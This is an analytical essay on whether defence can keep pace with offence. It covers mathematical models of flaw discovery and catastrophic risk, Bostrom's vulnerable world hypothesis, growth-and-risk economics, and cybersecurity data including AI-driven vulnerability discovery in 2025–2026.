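When each side finds only a small share of the flaws, the two mostly find different ones, so better tools give the attacker more to use. Once each side finds more than half, the defenders have found most of what the attacker finds, and better tools leave the attacker with less. The number of flaws the attacker can use therefore peaks at the halfway point. Out of 100 flaws, the attacker holds nine that the defenders have missed, whether each side finds 10 percent or 90 percent, so we can't tell from a count of the attacker's flaws which side of the peak a society is on. A rise in attacks might mean that defence is falling behind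 for good, or that the society has not yet reached the peak.

The overlap between the flaws each side finds is more informative. If the two sides search independently, the share of the flaws found by the attacker that defenders have also found equals *p*. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers had seldom found the flaws that defenders found, and Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the most sophisticated later study supported this but did not settle it. If Rescorla was right, software in those years was near the top of the table, where growth on both sides helps attackers.

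The happy ending at 99 percent depends on a finite stock of flaws, immediate repair and equal effort, and each of these can fail.

Programmers keep writing new software, which contains new flaws. Suppose attackers and defenders search independently, and the share of flaws each side finds rises from 50 to 90 percent. If the total number of flaws grows from 100 to 1,000 over the same period, the number known only to attackers rises from 25 to 90. To bring that number back to 25, each side would have to find more than 97 percent of the flaws. AI that both writes and checks code could raise or lower the number.

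Slow repair is a more serious problem for the argument. The last column of the table assumes that defenders have repaired only half the flaws they know about, and the attacker's stock then rises at every step, from 9.5 to 50. In this model, the stock eventually falls only if defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find, however good their tools become. Finding a flaw and writing a patch for it don't protect users, such as hospitals, until they install the patch.

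Attackers and defenders may also search with unequal effort. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, warns that the best AI systems may become too expensive for defenders to use on everything they own, while attackers can still afford to use them on one part. It compares this with the economics of human hacking, which already favour attackers. If attackers find 90 percent of the flaws in that part and defenders find 50 percent, attackers alone hold 45 of every 100 flaws there, compared with nine if both find 90 percent.

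Defenders can also have the better tools. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argued that the companies with the most computing power will tend to reach new AI capabilities first, and that others will follow as training gets cheaper. Defenders could use the interval to search for flaws. If their tool finds 90 percent of flaws while attackers' tools still find 50 percent, the number known only to attackers falls to five. But Pilz and colleagues cautioned that in some fields, perhaps including biotechnology, attackers may have such a large advantage that better models would not make up for it.

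The assumption that attackers and defenders search independently is the only one that would help defenders if it were false. Automated tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than human searchers do. If both sides found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would know of none that the defender had missed.

The risk can also remain high when the average number of flaws is low. At 99 percent, the attacker holds about one flaw on average, but has a 63 percent chance of holding at least one. If a single flaw is enough to shut down a power grid, the average can fall from 25 to one without much reducing the severity of the worst plausible event.

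### What AI could change

AI raises *p* for both sides and also affects the assumptions. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) looks at AI's effect on society as a whole, whereas Slayton compared particular opponents. It lists six factors: what a system can do, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards surround it, and the social conditions of its use.

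Most of these factors can help either side. A system that predicts protein shapes may lead to new treatments or to harmful agents. A model that anyone can download and modify lets both defenders and attackers adapt quickly. Access is also uneven, since people with poor internet connections may be exposed to AI-generated deception without being able to use AI against it. Like Schneier, Corsi and colleagues thought that attackers often have an inherent advantage. They did not say how much each factor counts, so their list is a guide to what to watch, but it can't by itself show whether defense is keeping pace.

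Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, looked only at computer security and collected nine common arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do. Defenders design their own networks, can monitor them, and outnumber the attackers. The last point is close to Kurzweil's argument about people and money. Attackers choose the target, the time and the goal, while defenders have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems working.

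The argument that attackers must get through every defence applies to a single attack, while the argument that they need only one success applies to many attempts, so the two are compatible. If a company has five independent layers of protection and each stops 90 percent of the attacks that reach it, one attack in 100,000 gets through. An attacker who can automate 100,000 attempts against many such companies should still expect one success on average. Cheap AI labour would make that many attempts more affordable, though it could also help defenders add layers.

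Lohn reviewed these arguments and 48 other features of conflict in cyberspace, and described 44 effects that AI might have. He found no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence, and called his individual assessments preliminary. He also thought it more useful to ask which way AI will shift the balance than where the balance now stands. That question suits a test of Kurzweil's claim, which is about a trend.

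The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, distinguishes AI's capabilities from its effects so far. AI systems can carry out or assist with several of the tasks in a cyberattack, and there is strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use them. As of February 2026, it was uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI agents could identify 77 percent of real software vulnerabilities in controlled settings, but the overall balance between attack and defence was unclear.

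The 77 percent covers only flaws that testers already knew about, and nobody knows how many others a program contains, so the model can't treat it as the share of all flaws found. It also doesn't measure how quickly anyone would make the repairs. If both sides independently found 77 percent of all flaws, the attacker alone would hold about 18 in 100, and further progress would favour defence.

Biology has a similar gap between what AI tools can do and the effect they have. In the same report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that evaluations usually test one AI tool at a time, whereas a real project might combine several, so it is unclear whether the results overstate or understate the risk. Researchers also disagree about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or gives novices abilities they lacked. The answer matters a lot for Kurzweil's claim, because giving novices new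 abilities would increase the number of possible attackers.

The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) makes a firmer forecast for computer security, concluding that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term and may later give defenders a structural advantage. The sequence matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's, but the reasoning is different. AI can reduce an attacker's work, such as finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, to fewer and faster steps. This is harder to do for defenders' work, which includes checking alerts, coordinating teams and keeping systems running. Defenders' later advantage would come from knowing their own systems, if they can learn to find and repair flaws continuously.

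Nobody can yet say how long the first period will last. The National Academies found no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs attack or defence, or to track how those abilities change, and AI's abilities are advancing faster than the methods for testing them. For most software flaws, a few bad years would cause large but recoverable losses. A danger that followed the same pattern and could kill millions of people at its peak might do so before defenders gained the advantage.

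## How reliable must protection be if one failure could be final?

Most defences can fail occasionally without causing permanent harm. A bank that loses money to fraud one year can earn it back the next, so its managers can judge their security by the average loss. The average is no use when a single failure could destroy a society, because there would be no later years in which to recover. A clean record proves little either, since a society with a one percent risk of destruction each year will probably survive its first fifty years.

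### How yearly risks accumulate

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. To last two years, a society must survive the first and then the second, so the two chances of survival multiply. If the hazards in successive years are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the chance of surviving *n* years is

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ).

When the yearly hazards are small, this is very close to *e* to the power −*H*, where *e* is about 2.718 and *H* is the sum of the yearly hazards. The table shows the result for four imaginary societies that start in 2026, 74 years before 2100.

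| Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving to 2100 | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving for all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% | 93% | 37% | 0 |
| Constant 1% | 48% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1% at first, halving every 10 years | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 1% at first, halving after 10 years, then after 20 more, then 40 more, and so on | 81% | 63% | 0 |

A society facing a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year will probably survive this century, but it has only about one chance in three of lasting a thousand years. If another society starts with a hazard of one percent a year and halves it every ten years, its cumulative hazard never exceeds about 0.144, with seven-eighths of that falling in the first thirty years. By about 2170, the second society is more likely to still exist than the first, even though its initial hazard was ten times higher.

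In the last row the hazard also falls forever, but so slowly that the total grows without limit. A society has some chance of lasting indefinitely only if its total future hazard is finite, so its protection has to keep improving fast enough. This condition matters less over shorter periods. The society in the last row is certain to fail eventually, but it has an even chance of lasting about 10,000 years.

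If one failure could be final, Kurzweil's forecast has to meet a higher standard. Defences against fraud succeed if they keep pace with it, but keeping pace with a threat of final catastrophe may only hold the risk constant, and any constant risk ends in disaster if it lasts long enough. Staying a fixed step ahead doesn't solve this if the same small risk remains every year, so defenders need to keep reducing it.

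*High risk, low reward*, a paper written for *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, compares short and long periods of danger. Someone with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend should put a lot of effort into surviving it, since the chance of reaching Monday is 64 percent. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year has practically no chance of surviving. Many people who think humanity is in great danger hope that the danger will be short, like the weekend. The astronomer Carl Sagan called a dangerous period that gives way to lasting safety a "time of perils". The paper questions whether we have good reason to expect that safety. People think the present is dangerous because new technologies are so destructive, but later technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who shares Kurzweil's expectation of rapid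 progress needs an answer to this argument, and that answer would have to come from his prediction about defence.

### When many people have the means

A short formula shows what defenders would have to achieve if Joy was right about the power of individuals. Suppose *N* people are able to cause a catastrophe, each has a yearly chance *q* of trying, and defences stop a share *d* of the attempts. Then, as long as the result is small,

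yearly hazard ≈ *N* × *q* × (1 − *d*).

If a million people have the means and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, the world should expect one attempt a year. To keep the annual chance of a successful attempt at 0.1 percent, defences must stop 99.9 percent of attempts. If the number of capable people grows tenfold and nothing else changes, defences must stop 99.99 percent. If they still stop only 99.9 percent, the annual chance of a successful attempt rises to one percent.

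By the same formula, if *N* doubles every five years, defenders must halve the share of attempts that get through every five years to hold the hazard steady. To halve the hazard every ten years, they must halve that share about every three years and four months.

Nobody could confirm such reliability from experience. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeds, an observer would need to see about 3,000 attempts fail in a row, which would take about 3,000 years at one attempt a year. Engineers can test parts of a defence much more often, but they can't reproduce a real attack by an opponent who has studied the defence.

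The physician John Sotos (2017) used a model of this kind in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long civilisations last, hoping to explain why astronomers see no sign of others. *E* is the number of people or states able to end civilisation, and *P* is the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*) to the power *E* × *y*, and half of all civilisations fail within about 0.7 / (*E* × *P*) years. Sotos counted only those whose attack would succeed, so *E* corresponds roughly to *N* × (1 − *d*) and falls as defences improve.

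He put *E* at about two at present, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology might raise it, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. He thought a few discoveries could quickly give 10,000 people the means to end civilisation. If each had a one in ten million chance of doing so each year, civilisation would have a one percent chance of ending within ten years and an even chance within about 700. He also imagined hospitals employing a million people to write genetic programs and package them in viruses for cancer patients. If each of them could end civilisation, *P* would have to be below one in a billion to keep the ten-year risk at one percent, which he called "perhaps an impossibility,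 given human nature".

These times shorten as the number of capable people grows. If *E* grows by one percent a year, a median lifetime of 600 years drops to about 190.

Sotos concluded that human civilisation can expect to last decades to centuries, but his figures don't support a forecast that firm. Writing papers on genetic techniques is very different from being able to build a weapon that ends civilisation, and he agreed that far fewer people were engineering organisms. His values for *P*, the yearly chance that each person able to end civilisation does so, are guesses. The formula is more useful for showing how small *E* × *P* must be, where *E* is the number of such people. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it must be less than 0.0007.

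He expected readers to object that somebody would develop a defence against any such weapon. He replied that attackers could have a long series of weapons, each needing its own defence. If a million different attacks are possible and each takes a year to counter, civilisation could remain exposed for a million years. This argument is strong against remedies for a single threat, such as a vaccine for one virus, but much weaker against protection that blocks many attacks at once, such as filtering the air.

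### Do attackers act independently, and does their number stay the same?

Sotos assumed that the capable people act independently and that their willingness never changes. Both assumptions affect the answer a good deal.

A war or an ideology could make many people willing to attack at the same time, and defences can also fail for a shared reason. Suppose a defence stops 99.9 percent of attempts. If each attempt has a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts a year bring a 63 percent chance of disaster every year. If instead there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the defence has a hole any attacker could use, a thousand attempts bring only a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, barely more than a handful would. The number of attackers therefore matters most when each of them tests the defence in a new way.

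Sotos also argued that his lifetimes are a best case, because letting *P* vary around its average could only shorten them. That is true if *P* varies from person to person, since one person who is certain to attack is enough. But if everyone shares the same *P* and we are unsure of its value, averaging the possible hazards before calculating survival can make survival look far less likely than it is. Suppose the yearly hazard is either 0.1 percent or 10 percent, with equal probability. The average is about 5 percent, which would give a 2 percent chance of lasting 74 years. The actual chance is 46 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the hazard is low.

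People's willingness to attack is also unlikely to stay constant. Some would acquire the skills because they wanted to attack, so the average scientist's intentions are a poor guide. Sotos also left out attacks that failed or did limited harm. Such an attack might inspire imitators, though it might also lead society to protect itself better, as the United States tried to do after September 11.

An earlier model shows how much these details matter. Sotos reports that in 2013 J. Cooper modelled ten billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population, and found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average. On those figures, there would be about 1,000 releases in the first year, so for nearly all of the 8,000 years humanity must be a small remnant with few attackers left in it. Cooper estimated only the time to extinction,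 which he defined as fewer than 4,000 people, whereas Sotos was asking how long technical civilisation lasts.

### Bostrom's urn

Sotos's calculation assumes that somebody has already found a way to end civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asked whether any such technology remains to be discovered. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not invented a black-ball technology yet, which Bostrom put down to luck, and it cannot uninvent a technology.

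Bostrom's main example is a world of "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's imagined world, anyone could make a bomb by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep such a simple method secret for long, nor could they remove glass, metal and batteries from the world. Bostrom thought many cities would be destroyed even if states responded with extreme surveillance and summary executions.

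Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, and countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together when vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom sets the bar for devastation below extinction, at the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

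He distinguished four kinds of vulnerability, and defensive technology has a different part to play in each.

Easy nukes are a type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. The danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much it can destroy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if they could spend that year making a germ that kills billions, Bostrom expected civilisation to fall within a few years. The formula for many attackers describes this case.

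In a type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong reasons to use a destructive technology. Bostrom imagined a Cold War in which either superpower could have destroyed the other's missiles by striking first. Here *N* might be two, but *q* is high. Defensive technology could increase the danger, since a shield that works well against weakened retaliation makes striking first more tempting.

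In a type-2b vulnerability, very many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, as they would if global warming were several times worse than it is. In a type-0 vulnerability, people use a technology that carries a hidden risk and destroy civilisation by accident. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, however, scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield six megatons, and it yielded fifteen. Kurzweil's concession about misuse covers neither type, because neither involves an attacker.

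Bostrom thought that even halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, whereas in the formula halving *q* halves the hazard. The difference comes from uncertainty about how powerful the technology will be. It might take one willing attacker to devastate civilisation, or a thousand, or a million. If every order of magnitude in such a range is equally likely, halving the number of attackers changes the outcome only if there were enough to begin with but fewer than twice as many as needed. The chance of that is about 10 percent over a thousandfold range and 5 percent over a millionfold range. A defence that stops half of all attacks has the same weakness, because if each of a hundred attacks would be fatal on its own, stopping fifty would not prevent the catastrophe.

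Bostrom called the hypothesis an open question, but added that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. It is hard to test because it sets no date, so a safe century would not refute it. It also doesn't directly contradict Kurzweil, because Bostrom accepted that a vulnerability closes once people can stop the harm at reasonable cost. The urn could hold a black ball, and civilisation could still be safe if the right protective invention came out first.

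In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objected that the urn makes invention look random, when each technology builds on earlier ones. A good mechanic can find the fault in a car without knowing every part, because he has a mental map of how the parts depend on one another. Ćirković thought researchers could map possible technologies in a similar way and locate the dangerous ones in advance, though he admitted that they are far from a complete map.

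Bostrom had already partly anticipated this, suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour and strings that pull other balls along. The remaining disagreement is about how much anyone can foresee, and nuclear physics is a discouraging example. Ernest Rutherford, a founder of the field, gave a speech dismissing useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine", and Szilard thought of the chain reaction after reading a newspaper report of it.

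Ćirković also objected that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, and proposed that totalitarianism helps to create it. He named the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, the surveillance that Bostrom considered as a remedy could radicalise some of the people being watched, so that *d* and *q* rise together. This possibility is another reason to doubt any model that holds intent constant, although a novel is not evidence of how often it happens.

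### Can a richer world buy its way to safety?

Neither the urn nor the formula explains why the hazard should fall, but *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) offers a reason. It argues that if any risky technology already exists, further development can reduce risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to want to spend more on safety.

Faster progress can improve the odds of survival, and showing this requires no economics. Suppose the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, and that society is on a path toward eventual safety. If society travels that path twice as fast, it spends half as long at every dangerous stage, so the total hazard halves. A 65 percent chance of survival would become 81 percent. If society stops advancing, it keeps its present hazard forever and eventually fails. As Aschenbrenner wrote in *The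 Risks of Stagnation*, published in Works in Progress, "we would simply stagnate at this high level of risk".

That argument assumes a safe destination. To explain why there might be one, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, wrote the yearly hazard as

hazard = *c* × *A*^α × *x*^β.

Here *c* is a constant (δ̄ in the paper), *A* is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume, and *x* is the share they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending it on protection or by banning profitable but risky activities. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the danger, and β measures how strongly this sacrifice reduces it.

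Suppose α is 1, β is 2 and technology doubles. If people consume everything they can, the hazard doubles. If they keep their old standard of living and devote all the gains to safety, *x* halves, and the hazard becomes 2 × ½ × ½, or half of what it was. If β were also 1, the same choice would leave the hazard unchanged. So as technology advances, the hazard can fall without people becoming poorer only if β is greater than α. Otherwise, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls toward zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation. Aschenbrenner's 2020 version similarly warned that it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

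People who can afford safety may still not choose it. The model has a single planner who weighs consumption now against the value of the future. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner gives up nothing for safety and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner then gives up a growing share of output for safety, and the hazard starts to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have used the same idea to explain why pollution may get worse and then better as a country grows richer.

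Lasting survival requires the hazard to fall fast enough that its total over time is finite. This happens only if the value of an extra dollar falls by more than half when consumption doubles. The parameter γ measures this decline. A doubling of consumption divides the value of an extra dollar by 2 to the power γ, so γ must be above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic studies that support a γ above 1.

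In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the hazard today is 0.1 percent. The hazard peaks in about 25 years at just under 0.2 percent, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent. After the peak, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Most of the danger therefore comes after the peak, spread over centuries. They chose α and β partly to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 percent illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

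The result also depends partly on the form of the equation, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that other formulas could replace it. Under this one, enough sacrifice can bring the hazard as close to zero as anyone likes. If even a perfectly run society still faced a hazard of 0.01 percent a year, perhaps from an attack that no defence can stop, the total would be infinite again.

### When faster growth makes things worse

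The benefit of faster technological growth depends on safety measures speeding up too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which danger grows with technology but safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. If technology grows slowly enough, the total hazard is finite, but faster growth makes it infinite and reduces the chance of lasting survival to zero. Slow approval of new vaccines could put defenders in this position.

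It also matters whether danger comes from technologies that already exist, called state risk, or from introducing new ones. If each invention carries a fixed risk when it first appears, like a ball from Bostrom's urn, inventing faster brings the same risks sooner without changing the total. If introducing several at once makes each more dangerous, faster growth can increase the total. The safest growth rate may then have an upper limit, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive", according to the latest version, as quoted in the newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

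2PM takes this to mean that slowing progress usually makes collapse more likely. In the model, this is true only of a society growing more slowly than the safest rate. A society growing faster than that would reduce its risk by slowing down, and nobody has measured the safest rate. The gains from speed can also be small. In the 2024 example, a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that their result is not an argument against regulation, because growth reduces risk largely by leading to severe regulation sooner.

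*High risk, low reward* criticised the 2020 version for treating consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared catastrophes would come from technology. The 2024 equation largely meets this objection by making technology itself raise the hazard. Another objection still applies. Safety research can create new risks, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one toward it.

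The most damaging objection is that real governments, unlike the planner, are tempted to leave shared protection to others. If a government has 15 percent of the world's people and cares only about its own citizens, it will count only 15 percent of the loss. If the planner in the 2024 example did the same, with technology and the world's wealth unchanged, the hazard would keep rising for most of a century before falling, and the chance of lasting survival would drop from 65 percent to roughly 20 percent.

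Rivalry between countries could be worse than neglect. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out in 2019 that fear of conquest can lead countries to spend on dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". This is Bostrom's type-2a vulnerability, and a model with one planner cannot represent it. As such countries grew richer, they might value safety more but still seek it by building weapons that put everyone at risk.

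## Has computer security borne him out?

Kurzweil's main evidence was the computer virus. It is also the easiest part of his case to check, because companies and governments have kept counting attacks, losses and repairs since he wrote.

When self-copying programs first appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they spread through. In October 2000 Kurzweil judged that the "immune system" of defences developed in response had been "largely effective". The term was partly literal, since engineers in the 1990s had built automated systems to recognise an unknown virus, work out a cure and send it to other machines within minutes. He put the damage viruses still did at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people got from computers and networks. In 2003 he told Congress that the danger remained "at a nuisance level" and that nobody would give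 up the internet because of it. He stressed that the industry had managed this with no regulation and no certification for its practitioners.

In 2000 he accepted the objection that computer viruses do not kill. By 2003 he thought they sometimes could, since hospitals use software to monitor patients in critical care and pilots rely on it to land aircraft. Both times he argued that a bigger threat brings a bigger response.

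Kurzweil did not show how he got the figure of a tenth of one percent, and it was bold even then. Five months earlier, the ILOVEYOU worm had spread around the world in about a day, and a common estimate put its cost near $10 billion. For that worm's damage alone to stay below a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks, the benefit had to exceed $10 trillion that year, roughly the output of the whole American economy. Such damage estimates rely heavily on guesses about lost working time and may be several times too high. His figure is best read as a claim that the damage was tiny compared with the benefit.

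### Worms, ransoms and losses

Two of the worst outbreaks came in 2017. In May, the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A young British researcher halted the worm within hours, after accidentally discovering an off switch. In June, NotPetya, which Western governments blame on Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine into multinational companies. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days, partly because a power cut in Ghana had kept one crucial server offline during the attack.

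Neither outbreak came close to destroying the internet. NotPetya's ten billion dollars in damage was about 0.01 percent of the world's output in 2017. If a tenth of that output was digital, the damage was slightly more than a tenth of one percent of the digital economy, so this one attack did as much damage as Kurzweil's estimate allows for a whole year. Most years have had no attack that costly, and his estimate holds up reasonably well as a rough average for self-copying programs. But both outbreaks ended as they did partly because of luck, which can't be credited to an immune system.

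Criminals have since turned to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted a record $1.25 billion in payments in 2023 and about $0.8 billion in 2024. It credited the fall partly to police action and to victims who refused to pay. Payments are a small part of the cost. The insurer UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom after an attack on one subsidiary, Change Healthcare, and spent about $3 billion in 2024 dealing with the attack.

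The FBI collects reports of internet crime, mostly from Americans. Reported losses rose from $1.07 billion in 2015 to $16.6 billion in 2024. The US Commerce Department valued the country's digital economy at about $2.6 trillion in 2022, so the 2024 losses come to roughly 0.6 percent of it, several times Kurzweil's figure. This comparison is somewhat unfair to him, because most of the money was lost to fraud, such as fake investments, rather than to viruses, and because people get more benefit from the internet than economic statistics record. But the FBI's data also understates losses, since many victims never report a crime and the ransomware total leaves out lost business.

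The rise in reported losses is harder to explain away. They grew about 15-fold in nine years, while the US economy grew by about 60 percent before adjusting for inflation. Even if the digital part of the economy tripled, reported losses per dollar of digital activity would still have grown about fivefold. Better reporting must account for some of that increase, though nobody knows how much.

Cyberattacks have also begun to kill people. Economists at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a 2024 attack on a blood-testing company had contributed to a patient's death.

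Kurzweil was therefore right that viruses would not destroy the network itself, which was the fear he set out to answer, but less right that the trouble would remain only a nuisance. His point about regulation is also dated, since a 2024 European Union law requires makers of digital products to deal with flaws in them.

### When AI began to find the flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find software vulnerabilities and how attackers use them. A disclosed vulnerability normally gets an entry, called a CVE, in a public catalogue. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that new CVEs rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Microsoft's monthly updates show the same surge. The July update covered 622 flaws,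 three times the previous record of 206, set in June (CyberScoop, 2026).

Google's researchers saw attacks on only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The number of exploited flaws still rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or from about 11 a month to about 18. Among exploited flaws that Google rates as high-risk, the count rose from 28 to 75 over the same periods, about four times the monthly rate.

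Some of these were zero-days, flaws that attackers use before a fix exists. They rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. The rest, which were already public, rose from fewer than three a month to between six and seven. This fits the researchers' suggestion that attackers may be using AI to exploit published flaws faster. It is also a problem for defenders, because announcing a fix reveals the flaw. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more were within a week.

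Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, reached calmer conclusions in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), his report on the first half of the year. The two sets of figures look quite different.

| | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Garrity |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | January to August | January to June |
| Exploited flaws | 141 | 495 |
| Growth in exploited flaws | About two-thirds more a month than in 2025 | 10% more than in the previous six months |
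| Exploited flaws as a share of new CVEs | 0.23% | 1.4% |
| Flaws found with AI | More serious on average | Exploited about as often as others |

VulnCheck counts nearly five times as many exploited flaws per month as Google does. It gathers first reports from 79 sources and includes flaws published in earlier years. A third of its cases are in software for running websites, much of it small add-ons for WordPress. Both totals leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

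They agree on the main point, that known flaws have multiplied much faster than exploited ones, but exploited ones have increased too. In VulnCheck's data, the share of known flaws that attackers use has fallen from 2.7 to 1.4 percent since late 2023. Harm can still grow while that share falls, because the thousands of flaws nobody used don't reduce the damage to a hospital that is attacked.

The disagreement about AI-found flaws is smaller than it looks. Half of the flaws that Google attributes to AI would let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of the rest. Google's researchers think much of this difference arises because people point the tools at sensitive parts of important systems. VulnCheck measured what attackers did, and found that they had used 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3 percent. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could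 plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent. Both data sets consist mainly of flaws that defenders found and disclosed, so a flaw that a criminal finds with AI and keeps secret won't be correctly attributed in either.

It is not clear that attackers have become faster either. Garrity reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in the two years before, so most of the speed-up must have come after the first month. Part of the drop may reflect a rise in newly published flaws, which would lower the average age of the flaws attackers choose even if nobody worked faster.

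*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives far more alarming figures. It cites a website that puts the average time from disclosure to exploitation at 2.3 years in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. But the average for recent flaws will always look short, because a flaw disclosed in March that attackers first use in December can't yet be in April's data. VulnCheck's figure of 80 days is probably more reliable, although it also depends on when somebody notices an attack.

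Other evidence suggests some real acceleration. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws under confirmed attack rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have found the flaw in time to prevent that.

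### Machines that find and machines that repair

A government contest had suggested in 2025 that AI could repair software flaws as readily as find them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that had to work without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse. In the final that August, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86 percent, up from 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. They repaired 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and also found 18 real flaws. This result would have been very encouraging if writing a correct patch were the hard part of defence.

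The larger trial began on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair it before attackers had a comparable tool. IAPS reports that Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits, mainly to large technology companies, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

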